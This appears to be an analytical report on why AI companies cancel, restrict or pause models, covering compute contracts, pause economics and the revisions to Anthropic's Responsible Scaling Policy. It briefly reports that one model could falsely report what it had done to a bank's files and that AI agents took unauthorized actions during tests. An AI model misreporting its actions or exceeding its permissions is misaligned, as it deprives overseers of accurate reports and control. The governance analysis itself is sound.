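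According to Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Attackers could have used the same abilities, so in April 2026 Anthropic released the model only to selected organizations, for defensive use. It released a safer version in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also began with a limited group when it released GPT-6 Astra.

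A restricted release lets a company use much of what it has prepared. The model can earn money and attract attention while the company works on safeguards, so the company gives up less than it would by cancelling. This works when the main danger is what customers might do with the model, because the company can choose its customers. It would have helped less with GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model could still have given a false report of what it had done to a bank's files, even if OpenAI trusted the bank completely.

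### Cancellations nobody hears about

All these cases are public, but most cancellations probably are not. By the middle of 2023, OpenAI had dropped Arrakis, a model that was meant to run ChatGPT more cheaply but did not meet expectations. The public found out in October through a press report that Fortune (2023) summarized. Without that leak, Arrakis would not appear on any list of canceled models. Outsiders know how long Anthropic held back Claude only because Anthropic told them.

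This does more than make cancellations look rare. Preparing a launch also makes a cancellation more visible, since customers and journalists may already know that a model is coming. The public record can then suggest the opposite of the truth. Here is an invented example with 200 models, half of which have a launch ready when the test results arrive:

| | Launch prepared | Launch not prepared |
|---|---|---|
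| Models | 100 | 100 |
| Bad test results | 20 | 20 |
| Canceled after a bad result | 10 | 18 |
| Cancellations that become public | 5 | 0 |
| Share of known models canceled | 5 of 95 (5%) | 0 of 82 (0%) |

In this example, preparation makes companies much less willing to cancel. After a bad result, they cancel half of the prepared models and nine tenths of the others. But someone who reads only the news will find five canceled models that had a prepared launch and none that lacked one, and may conclude that preparation makes companies more careful. Nobody knows the real numbers, so collecting more news stories would not solve the problem.

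Medical researchers faced a similar difficulty with drug trials, because disappointing results often went unpublished. In 2005 leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register new trials before enrolling the first patient, so that even a trial with unpublished results has an entry in a registry. AI companies could register a model when they start preparing its release, before they know its test results.

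Each entry would need the planned launch date, the money already spent and still to be spent, and any contracts that depended on the release. The company would also have to record beforehand which tests could stop the launch and what score the model needed. Later it would add every result, including retests, and note who made the decision and whether they had worked on the launch. It would count delays, restricted releases and replacement versions separately, because otherwise it would have to record GPT-6.1 Astra as either a complete cancellation or a slightly late launch. An outside auditor could keep the entries confidential for a few years.

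OpenAI has proposed documentation that would supply part of this. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a safety case, a full argument from evidence about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But a company writes a safety case when it wants to continue, so if it abandons a model early, it may never write one. The model would then be missing from the safety files as well as the news.

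The comparison would be hard even with complete records, because companies prepare most for the models they expect to do well. Researchers could compare models that missed the required score by a similar margin and check whether those with more preparation were more likely to be released anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the table, they would need about 20 bad results in each group. If companies canceled 80% of the prepared models after bad results and 90% of the others, they would need about 200 in each group. No single company tests that many frontier models, so several would have to pool their records.

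## The data center buildout and the choice to slow down

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI little, partly because it could use the same servers for the next version. Slowing AI development as a whole would be harder. AI companies have ordered computing capacity years ahead, expecting revenue from better models to pay for it. If they or a government later want to slow down, the companies will still have to pay for much of that capacity.

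### What the companies have promised to buy

The largest published figures mix contracts a company must pay, contracts it can leave, and plans it has only announced. The firmest commitment is a *take-or-pay* contract, under which the customer pays for reserved capacity once the supplier delivers it, even if the capacity sits unused (Sean, 2026, *Take-or-Pay vs Purchase Commitment*).

Anthropic's terms are the best known, because it had to publish them before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its compute commitments total $900.9 billion and run to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of that is for leases that had not begun by the end of September, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) from AIStockWire, a small site that tracks AI contracts, and Anthropic can terminate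 some of them. AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's other contracts as non-cancelable. Three of those contracts require Anthropic to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

Anthropic's deals with SpaceX are much easier to exit. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027. At full delivery Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month, so it would pay about $9 billion during the notice period.

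OpenAI has signed contracts worth $730.4 billion, but public documents don't show whether it can cancel $688 billion of that. It also raised the computing target it gave investors from $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). These targets are projections, which OpenAI can revise without breaking a contract.

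Google's parent company, Alphabet, lists $1.08 trillion of commitments in its latest quarterly filing (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026), nearly eight times as much as a year earlier (金融界, *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元*, 2026).

| Company | Commitments in late 2026 | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | $1.08 trillion | equipment, energy and leases, running past 2031 |
| Anthropic | $900.9 billion | $441.7 billion marked non-cancelable |
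| Meta | over $800 billion | nearly half is for leases not yet begun, payable over up to 30 years |
| OpenAI | $730.4 billion | cancellation terms mostly undisclosed |
| SpaceX | sells up to $120.5 billion to Anthropic | either side can cancel from early 2027 |

Adding up the rows would count some money twice. Google, for example, will spend part of what Anthropic pays it on chips and buildings that already appear in Google's total.

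### Ordering before the revenue is known

In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the risk of these orders on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Building or reserving a data center takes one to two years, so a company has to guess its revenue that far ahead. Anthropic's revenue was about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. If the company assumed this would continue, it could order $1 trillion of computing a year for the end of 2027, but growth that arrived a year late would then be enough to ruin it. Even if revenue came to $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could prevent bankruptcy (Fortune, 2026).

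Amodei said Anthropic had therefore ordered less than its growth rate suggested. Two months earlier, according to EconoTimes, he had said the company planned around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, which it expected to beat about nine times in ten.

A small example shows what this has to do with slowing down. Suppose a company earns 50 a year and must now order capacity for two years' time. It expects revenue to double each year, to 200, so it considers ordering computing that costs 120 a year. A cautious order would cost 60. Leaving out all other costs, it can expect these results:

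| Revenue in two years | Large order (120) | Small order (60) |
|---|---|---|
| 200, as expected | profit of 80 | not enough capacity for all its customers |
| 100, a year late | loss of 20 | profit of 40 |

Now suppose that revenue doubles to 100 in the first year, as planned, but the company then finds a safety problem and wants to stop training new models for a year. If revenue stays at 100 during the pause, the accounts look the same as if growth had come a year late. The company loses 20 with the large order and makes 40 with the small one. A company that can survive late growth can therefore also survive a pause of about the same length. Amodei was talking about demand, but the caution he described also makes a pause easier to afford. It would help less if weak demand and a pause came at once, because the same reserves would have to cover both.

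### Why slowing down gets more expensive

The company has not yet paid for the large order, so the order is not quite a sunk cost. But if the company owes the 120 whether it trains or pauses, the bill alone is no reason to prefer training. The contract still affects the decision in two ways. Stopping training saves almost nothing under a take-or-pay contract, whereas a company that rents capacity by the month would save money. And if a pause would leave the company unable to pay, its owners have a strong reason to avoid one.

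Anthropic acknowledges this pressure, telling investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly in order to generate the cash flows necessary" to meet its commitments (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Zinner notes that it can leave the Google, Amazon and Microsoft agreements only if the supplier seriously breaks them, so pausing for safety would not give it a way out. For society, though, most of these payments are a transfer, like the cancellation fee in the first example. If Anthropic went bankrupt, the data centers would still exist and someone else could rent them. Anthropic's owners therefore have more reason to keep going than the public does.

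Anthropic's financing adds to the pressure, because some of it depends on growth. Google has offered up to $20 billion on conditions that include revenue targets, and Amazon up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. If revenue fell during a pause, Google could withhold its money just when Anthropic needed it. Broadcom, which designs chips, will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to rent chips. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, a debt of $10 billion grows to $10.9 billion after one year and about $15.4 billion after five, whether or not Anthropic has released anything new.

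Chips also lose value as better ones appear. If chips worth $50 billion have a useful life of five years, leaving them idle for one year wastes roughly $10 billion. A take-or-pay contract shifts most of this loss from the owner to the customer. The loss might be smaller if every company paused, since fewer buyers would pay for newer chips.

Power agreements can last longer than the chips. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to restart. In 2025 Ohio's utility regulator ruled that large new data centers served by AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The rule protects other customers from paying for power lines that a data center never needs, but it makes closing a data center more expensive. However, a utility can sell spare electricity to almost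 anyone, so power contracts should be easier to renegotiate than leases on specialized chips.

Jobs and taxes matter mainly to local governments, as they did at Shoreham. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2024 that a typical data center employs about 1,500 people at the peak of construction and only about 50 once it opens. A town would therefore lose far more jobs from a halt to construction than from a halt to training. Whether the machines are training a new model or running an old one makes little difference to the town, as long as the building stays in use.

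### Serving customers instead of training

Companies can use much of the same hardware for *inference*, which means running finished models for customers. This is the best argument against the idea that the buildout rules out a slowdown. Building on this argument, *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes that the US government require each leading company to use at least 70% of its computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research. The company could use the other 5% to make its models more capable. For a full pause, the customers' share would rise to 100%, and the company would have to leave idle any computing it could not sell.

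The company would have to publish the results of its safety research and most of the code. Regulators can't easily tell safety research from capabilities research, but a company that used the 25% safety share to improve its models would have to share the improvements with its rivals. The group would start the safety share at about 5% and raise it once the system seemed to work. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check how they used their computing power.

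Companies could try to get around these limits by buying training data generated by another firm's AI, or by training on records of what their customers did. The AI Futures Project proposes that they agree to do neither. It admits that a company could still generate data before a pause began, and that engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. It also thinks a fixed percentage slows progress most at fairly low levels of capability, whereas it would prefer to save the time for later, more dangerous stages.

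Simplified figures that Amodei gave on the podcast suggest that such a rule could be affordable. In his example, a company pays $100 billion a year for computing, uses half of it to earn $150 billion from customers, and trains models with the rest, for a profit of $50 billion. If it stops training but keeps the same computing and sales, its profit doesn't change. Any extra sales from the freed capacity would raise it. Revenue would have to fall by more than a third before it failed to cover the computing bill.

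Anthropic is further from that balance. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research, which would put the customers' share at about 20%. Zinner's figures imply a smaller total of about $9 billion and a customers' share of about 27%. To reach 70%, Anthropic would have to roughly triple that share, and it might have to cut its prices to find enough buyers.

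Customers might also lose interest in models that no longer improve. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, argued that a company that stopped training would stay profitable for about two months and then lose its margins, because its model would no longer be the best. Amodei agreed that a company serving only its current models would fall behind. But this argument assumes its rivals keep training. If all the leading American companies stopped together, they could lose ground only to companies elsewhere. The AI Futures Project estimates China would take about a year to catch up.

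Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how long it could afford a pause. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If a pause froze revenue at that level, it would cover nearly all of the $70.7 billion of the commitments that fall due in the year from October 2026. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, which raised another $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It could probably afford a one-year pause even after paying its staff.

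A longer pause would be much harder. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments come to about $117 billion a year. If revenue were still $67 billion, Anthropic would be short by $50 billion a year before wages and other costs. It would need more sales from its existing models, or suppliers willing to wait for their money.

OpenAI seems to have less room to slow down. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). It expects to use up $278 billion in cash by 2030 even if its revenue grows tenfold (Shilov, 2026, *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*). It therefore depends on investors who believe in that growth, and a pause could drive them away. How badly this would hurt OpenAI depends partly on contracts whose terms are not public.

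### Which investors would still lose

Even if a paused company could pay its bills, its shareholders would probably lose a lot. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in the spring of 2026, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026). That was about 21 times its annual revenue at the second-quarter rate of $11.6 billion per quarter, reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Few people would pay that much for a company that had stopped growing.

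Anthropic's shareholders could not easily force it to resume training. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company has 50.1% of the general votes, and a trust without a financial interest can elect most of the directors. The law also requires Anthropic to weigh its public mission against profit. But shareholders can sell their shares, and a low share price would make raising more money expensive. Anthropic would also still have to pay its debts to suppliers.

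Lenders would do better than shareholders as long as the lease payments continued. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were reportedly arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes the plan, which nobody had publicly confirmed at that point. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders would depend on what the chips were still worth, though Broadcom was to cover some of that risk for the safest part of the debt.

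A slowdown would hurt chipmakers and construction firms even if every existing chip stayed in use, because they earn their money from building new data centers. Companies that already own capacity might gain if others stopped adding more. Firms in the AI industry therefore don't all share an interest in avoiding a slowdown, and a pause in training that allowed unlimited sales to customers would meet less resistance than one that left machines idle.

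### Cuts, delays and the fall in AI shares

Companies have changed their building plans before. In April 2025 Microsoft said it was slowing or pausing some early projects, including a $1 billion plan in Ohio. Early projects are the easiest to drop, as LILCO found with the reactors it had not started to build. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft also cut its expected spending for the year by $5 billion, to $170 billion. This cut was small and not really a choice, since other companies were late in delivering capacity.

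OpenAI's announced totals have changed much more. In late 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The company later set a target of $600 billion through 2030, then raised it to $856 billion. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks despite its contracts. Commitments on this scale evidently don't prevent a short stop, but two weeks put little strain on anyone's finances.

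The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 might have been a better test. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on November 5 alone, and two weeks later American indexes stood at seven-month lows. Anthropic's shares began trading that day and closed 17% above their offering price (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors were still willing to finance at least one AI company on a very large scale. Weaker companies that rely on loans may have had a harder time.

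The fall could hardly have changed spending in 2026. At the end of October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft forecast that they would spend a combined $720–740 billion that year, and they had already spent more than $515 billion of it by the end of September. Any effect would appear in their 2027 plans, which they normally publish early in the new year, and firm contracts would delay the effect further.

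Even if lower share prices slow construction, they may not make companies more cautious about their models. A company that can no longer raise money cheaply by selling shares depends more on revenue, and so on its next release. It could then build fewer data centers but face stronger pressure to launch.

The contracts also don't explain all of the industry's reluctance to slow down, because the companies that order the most capacity are probably those that were most determined to continue anyway. Late deliveries could help separate the two explanations, much as accidental price changes did in Guenzel's study of takeovers. If companies whose capacity happened to arrive on time were less willing to pause than similar companies still waiting for theirs, the capacity itself would probably be part of the reason.

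### Proposals to stop building

Some campaigners want to halt construction. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centers, citing electricity bills, water use and emissions. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one the same month, arguing that democracy needed time to catch up with AI and that otherwise the benefits would go mostly to the very rich. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop construction until Congress passed safeguards. By mid-November, according to AIStockWire, voters in eight Ohio towns had approved bans on data centers above 25 megawatts.

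Opponents reply that a moratorium would reduce jobs and tax revenue, send construction abroad and help China catch up. They also argue that the remedy for higher electricity bills is better pricing, such as Ohio's 85% rule, rather than a ban. The pricing argument answers the complaint about bills fairly well but doesn't address worries about AI itself.

The objection that builders will go elsewhere is strongest against local bans. Amodei estimated that the industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026. A 25-megawatt site is at most 0.25% of that, so a company turned away by eight towns can look for another. A national ban would be harder to avoid, though companies could still build in other countries.

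A construction halt would also take time to slow AI. Data centers take one to two years to build, so a halt would limit the computing available in 2028 more than what companies can use today, and they could keep training with everything they already had. Early on, it could stop them from taking on new commitments. The company in the example could not place an order for 120, so it could not end up needing revenue of 120 to survive.

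A halt to construction might also make a pause in training safer to end. If companies stop training but keep installing chips, they will have far more computing power when they start again. The AI Futures Project warns that progress could then become very fast, especially after a long international pause. Limiting construction would keep this stockpile smaller. But it would also make computing power scarcer, which would raise prices for customers and strengthen the companies that already have the most.

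### When a government depends on the buildout

A government can order every company under its authority to stop at the same time, which removes much of their fear of losing customers to each other. It also doesn't owe Google or Amazon for reserved capacity. But it may have reasons of its own to keep the boom going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* attributes about 40% of the American stock market to AI and estimates that about a third of the country's wealth is in those shares. If a slowdown cut their price by 30%, Americans would lose about a tenth of their wealth on paper. Officials could hesitate to cause such a loss even if every AI company could pay its bills.

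This dependence is harder to undo than a company's. Anthropic could ask Google to accept later payments, but a government can't renegotiate with millions of people who hold AI shares in their pensions. The fall in share prices makes a government's position harder to predict, because investors have less left to lose but officials may be more afraid of setting off another drop. Nobody has shown that this fear has stopped a government from acting. Axios also mentions the fear of falling behind China, which could deter officials from acting even if nobody owned AI shares.

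A government could make a pause easier for companies by letting them postpone payments or by covering part of their losses, as New York's settlement did for LILCO. If it promised this in advance, though, companies would have less reason to order cautiously. In the example, the company would choose the large order more readily if it knew taxpayers would cover the loss of 20. It might work better for the government to help only companies whose contracts already let them cut or delay their orders during a pause. Suppliers would charge more for such contracts, so companies would pay part of the cost of that flexibility while still deciding how much to buy.

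## Anthropic's plan for a pause, 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on September 19, 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards were not keeping up with its models (Anthropic, 2023). It also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause". Anthropic made these promises long before it owed its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. By the summer of 2026, the policy no longer contained either promise.

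### How the promise worked

The RSP consisted of *if-then commitments*, which were promises to adopt specified safeguards if a model had specified dangerous abilities. Anthropic sorted these abilities and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs.

ASL-1 was for systems that plainly couldn't cause a catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chess program was one example. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable for that knowledge to be much use. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Anthropic put off defining ASL-4 but promised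 to write the tests for it before training any ASL-3 model.

Anthropic's plan required separate safeguards for having a model and for using it. Anthropic had to make the weights hard to steal before training an ASL-3 model. Experts also had to have tried and failed to get the model to help cause a catastrophe before anyone could use it.

Anthropic tried to leave itself room to stop before a model became dangerous. It planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that also counts better techniques. The tests were meant to give a warning at about one-sixth of the level that worried the company. Suppose the danger starts at 600 units, so the tests give a warning at 100. A model tested at 99 units would pass, but its next test would come at 396, and the company would get the warning before the model reached 600.

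If a test triggered and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If it decided the test had been too cautious, it would write a new one and resume training. If the danger was real, training would wait for the safeguards. This plan was far more precise than anything OpenAI is known to have had for GPT-4o, but here too one company ran the tests, could replace them and judged the results.

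The only stated exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless AI project was about to cause a global catastrophe. The board could also revise the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial interest in Anthropic and can now elect most of its directors.

The plan for the pause was short. Staff would work on the missing safeguards, and customers would keep the models they already had. Anthropic also promised to document and test its procedure for stopping. It gave no figure for the cash it would hold or the length of the pause. Still, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for policies like the RSP, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the RSP.

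### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

| Version | Date | Main change to the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Promise to pause, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Looser testing rules and a wider exception |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | No duty to write the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrower security standard for ASL-3 |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | No promise to pause alone |
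| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Reminder that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | New threshold for automated AI research |

In its public log of the revisions, Anthropic (2026) admits to several lapses in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area staff had not designed the tests to leave the sixfold margin. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush them. It also dropped the fixed margin because nobody could yet estimate one with confidence.

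Those are sensible reasons, but fixed numbers had been among the few parts of the policy outsiders could check. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay from June 2026, reports that SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 within a week. SaferAI lowered it again, to 1.7, a year later.

The October revision also widened the exception, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The exception had concerned rogue states, but Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if an ordinary competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

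In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below it. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

The revision of May 14, 2025 is harder to judge. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had excluded only one kind of insider from the threats it covered, a highly sophisticated employee controlled by a foreign state. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

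Anthropic explained that its main worry at this level was large numbers of people getting biological or chemical weapons advice from an unguarded model. They would be more likely to do that by tricking the model than by stealing it, and few employees were capable of stealing it anyway. But one theft could be enough if the thief published the weights. The timing could be innocent, since people often discover that a requirement is excessive only when they have to meet it. It would also look the same if Anthropic had found that it could not meet the requirement by May 22. The published explanation covers the threats but not whether the company was ready. In this version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

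### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and no longer promised to pause unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had also been inconclusive, and by the time such trials finish, stronger models are available. Anthropic had added the safeguards when it was in doubt, but that doubt weakened its case for asking governments and other companies to do the same.

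In 2023 Anthropic also hoped that by the time models became this capable, governments around the world would see the danger and cooperate. Instead, policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress in federal politics.

The safeguards for higher levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that describes a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers that standard "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

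Anthropic had warned in 2023 that higher safety levels might require technical breakthroughs and had planned to pause if they didn't come in time, so that difficulty doesn't fully explain why it later dropped the pause. Its decisive argument, in version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one developer stops while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful will set the pace. The one that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research. In 2023 Anthropic had taken nearly the opposite view, writing in a footnote that dangerous models elsewhere did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

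A pause by one company makes the world safer if its next model would add more risk than its rivals would add once it had fallen behind. If the model would add a 2% chance of catastrophe and falling behind would add 1%, the company should pause, and if the figures were reversed, it should continue. The risk from falling behind should grow with the length of the pause, because a company loses little ground in a few weeks. This makes Anthropic's argument much stronger against an open-ended pause than against a short one. Anthropic has a financial interest in believing that falling behind would be dangerous, and it conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

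### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of promises that depend on competitors. Two of these promises apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
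| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Match their safety overall, and delay as needed until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for the change, and it may well be the most dangerous one. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so. It also expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Both promises require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so Anthropic is free to continue when it is unsure.

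### The critics and GovAI

Critics object that Anthropic dropped its promise just when it was about to apply. The dates partly support them. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Once a model crossed this threshold, the old policy required the company to show how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The new policy doesn't require this at that level. But Anthropic wasn't simply avoiding the work, because on the day of the announcement it also published a report on much the same risk for a model it believed was still below the threshold. It also said openly that it was rewriting the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

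*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* blames investors' expectations of growth for Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. The company was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it. Anthropic explicitly committed to pausing in the first version, and a year later it added a clause about rivals who refused to match the commitment. The essay wrongly claims that the first version had the clause but no explicit commitment. The correct history strengthens the critics' case because it adds another step in which Anthropic weakened the promise.

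Williams and Freund were also negative at first, mainly because the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and they doubt a written report would get the same reaction. They became more favorable after closer study. The old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could badly hurt the company. They also preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, and it now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. However, the company still largely grades its own work, and others may copy the weaker promise without the reports. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals.

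Their preference for honesty is convincing if the promise already gave no protection. But even a promise that a company would keep one time in five gives some, and withdrawing it removes that protection.

### Pausing without a promise

Within months of dropping the commitment, Anthropic did pause some of its work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped the riskier training exercises for unreleased models, along with some security tests, for several weeks after AI agents acted without permission during such tests. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave pretraining researchers work on safeguards. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. By September most of the training had resumed.

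On November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading, the company announced a longer delay. It had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Customers kept the current models, as expected under the 2023 plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that the industry had to slow down. He also said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

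The delay surprised some close observers. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is weak evidence that investors favor restraint, because rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had been spreading all weekend. Six weeks without a new training run also costs far less than a year without one, which a serious problem might require.

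### Did the promise make a difference?

There is no public record of Anthropic pausing training under the policy while the promise was in force, and the known pauses came later. Williams and Freund had thought all along that the company was unlikely to pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* mentions a prediction market on the question, where the estimated chance fell from about a third to 2%. The promise may never have had any effect, but a promise that worked perfectly would also have produced no pauses, because the safeguards would always have been ready in time.

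Anthropic believes that something like this happened with ASL-3. To comply with its own standard, it developed increasingly accurate filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, and it found the cost reasonable. This is plausible, since the teams building the filters knew that a launch depended on them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and some companies built similar filters. Anthropic takes this as a sign of its influence, but companies might have built the filters without any promise.

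One goal in the roadmap that replaced the promise to pause was an internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons filters. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders the company rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on October 6, 2026, nearly three months early. So a public deadline can be enough to get the work done, even when missing it would not stop a launch. But Anthropic chose this goal itself and had moderate confidence of reaching it, whereas the promise to pause was for safeguards that it might fail to build.

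The third possibility is that growth and competition gradually weakened the promise. Anthropic's value rose before each major revision, but it was rising nearly all the time, so any change would have followed an increase. In the month it dropped the promise, Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models. It lost a $200 million contract and told a court that billions in revenue were at risk. It was evidently still willing to give up money for a principle, although refusing a customer does not let a rival overtake it in training, as a pause could.

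The last two explanations can both be right. A company that has promised to pause and is approaching a danger threshold can build the safeguards, pause, or rewrite the promise and damage its reputation. If it would lose 5 by building the safeguards, 20 by pausing and 10 by rewriting, it builds the safeguards. At the next threshold the loss from building them is 200, so it rewrites the promise. Growth may meanwhile have raised the loss from pausing from 20 to 100, but this doesn't change the decision, because rewriting was already the smaller loss. Growth would matter if the loss from rewriting were 50, because the company would then have paused while it was small and rewritten the promise once it was large.

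In this example, the promise is useful only while Anthropic can afford the safeguards. Once it can't, the promise lasts only if breaking it would hurt Anthropic more than pausing would. Experimenters have tested whether people obey stopping rules they wrote themselves, but Anthropic could also change its rule, with its board's approval, without breaking it.

Internal records could show which explanation is right. The promise probably had an effect if Anthropic held back Claude Opus 4 until the filters were ready, or spent more on them as the launch approached. It probably had none if Anthropic had planned the same filters before September 2023. Early drafts of version 3.0 might show whether Anthropic started from security standards it could not meet or from the downsides of a pause. Outsiders could compare how long Anthropic took to protect its models with how long companies that never promised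 to pause took to protect models of similar ability. They could also watch whether Anthropic's safeguards now fall behind its models. If they don't, that will prove little, because the security incidents of 2026 gave the company other reasons to invest in safeguards.

### What a company would need to be ready

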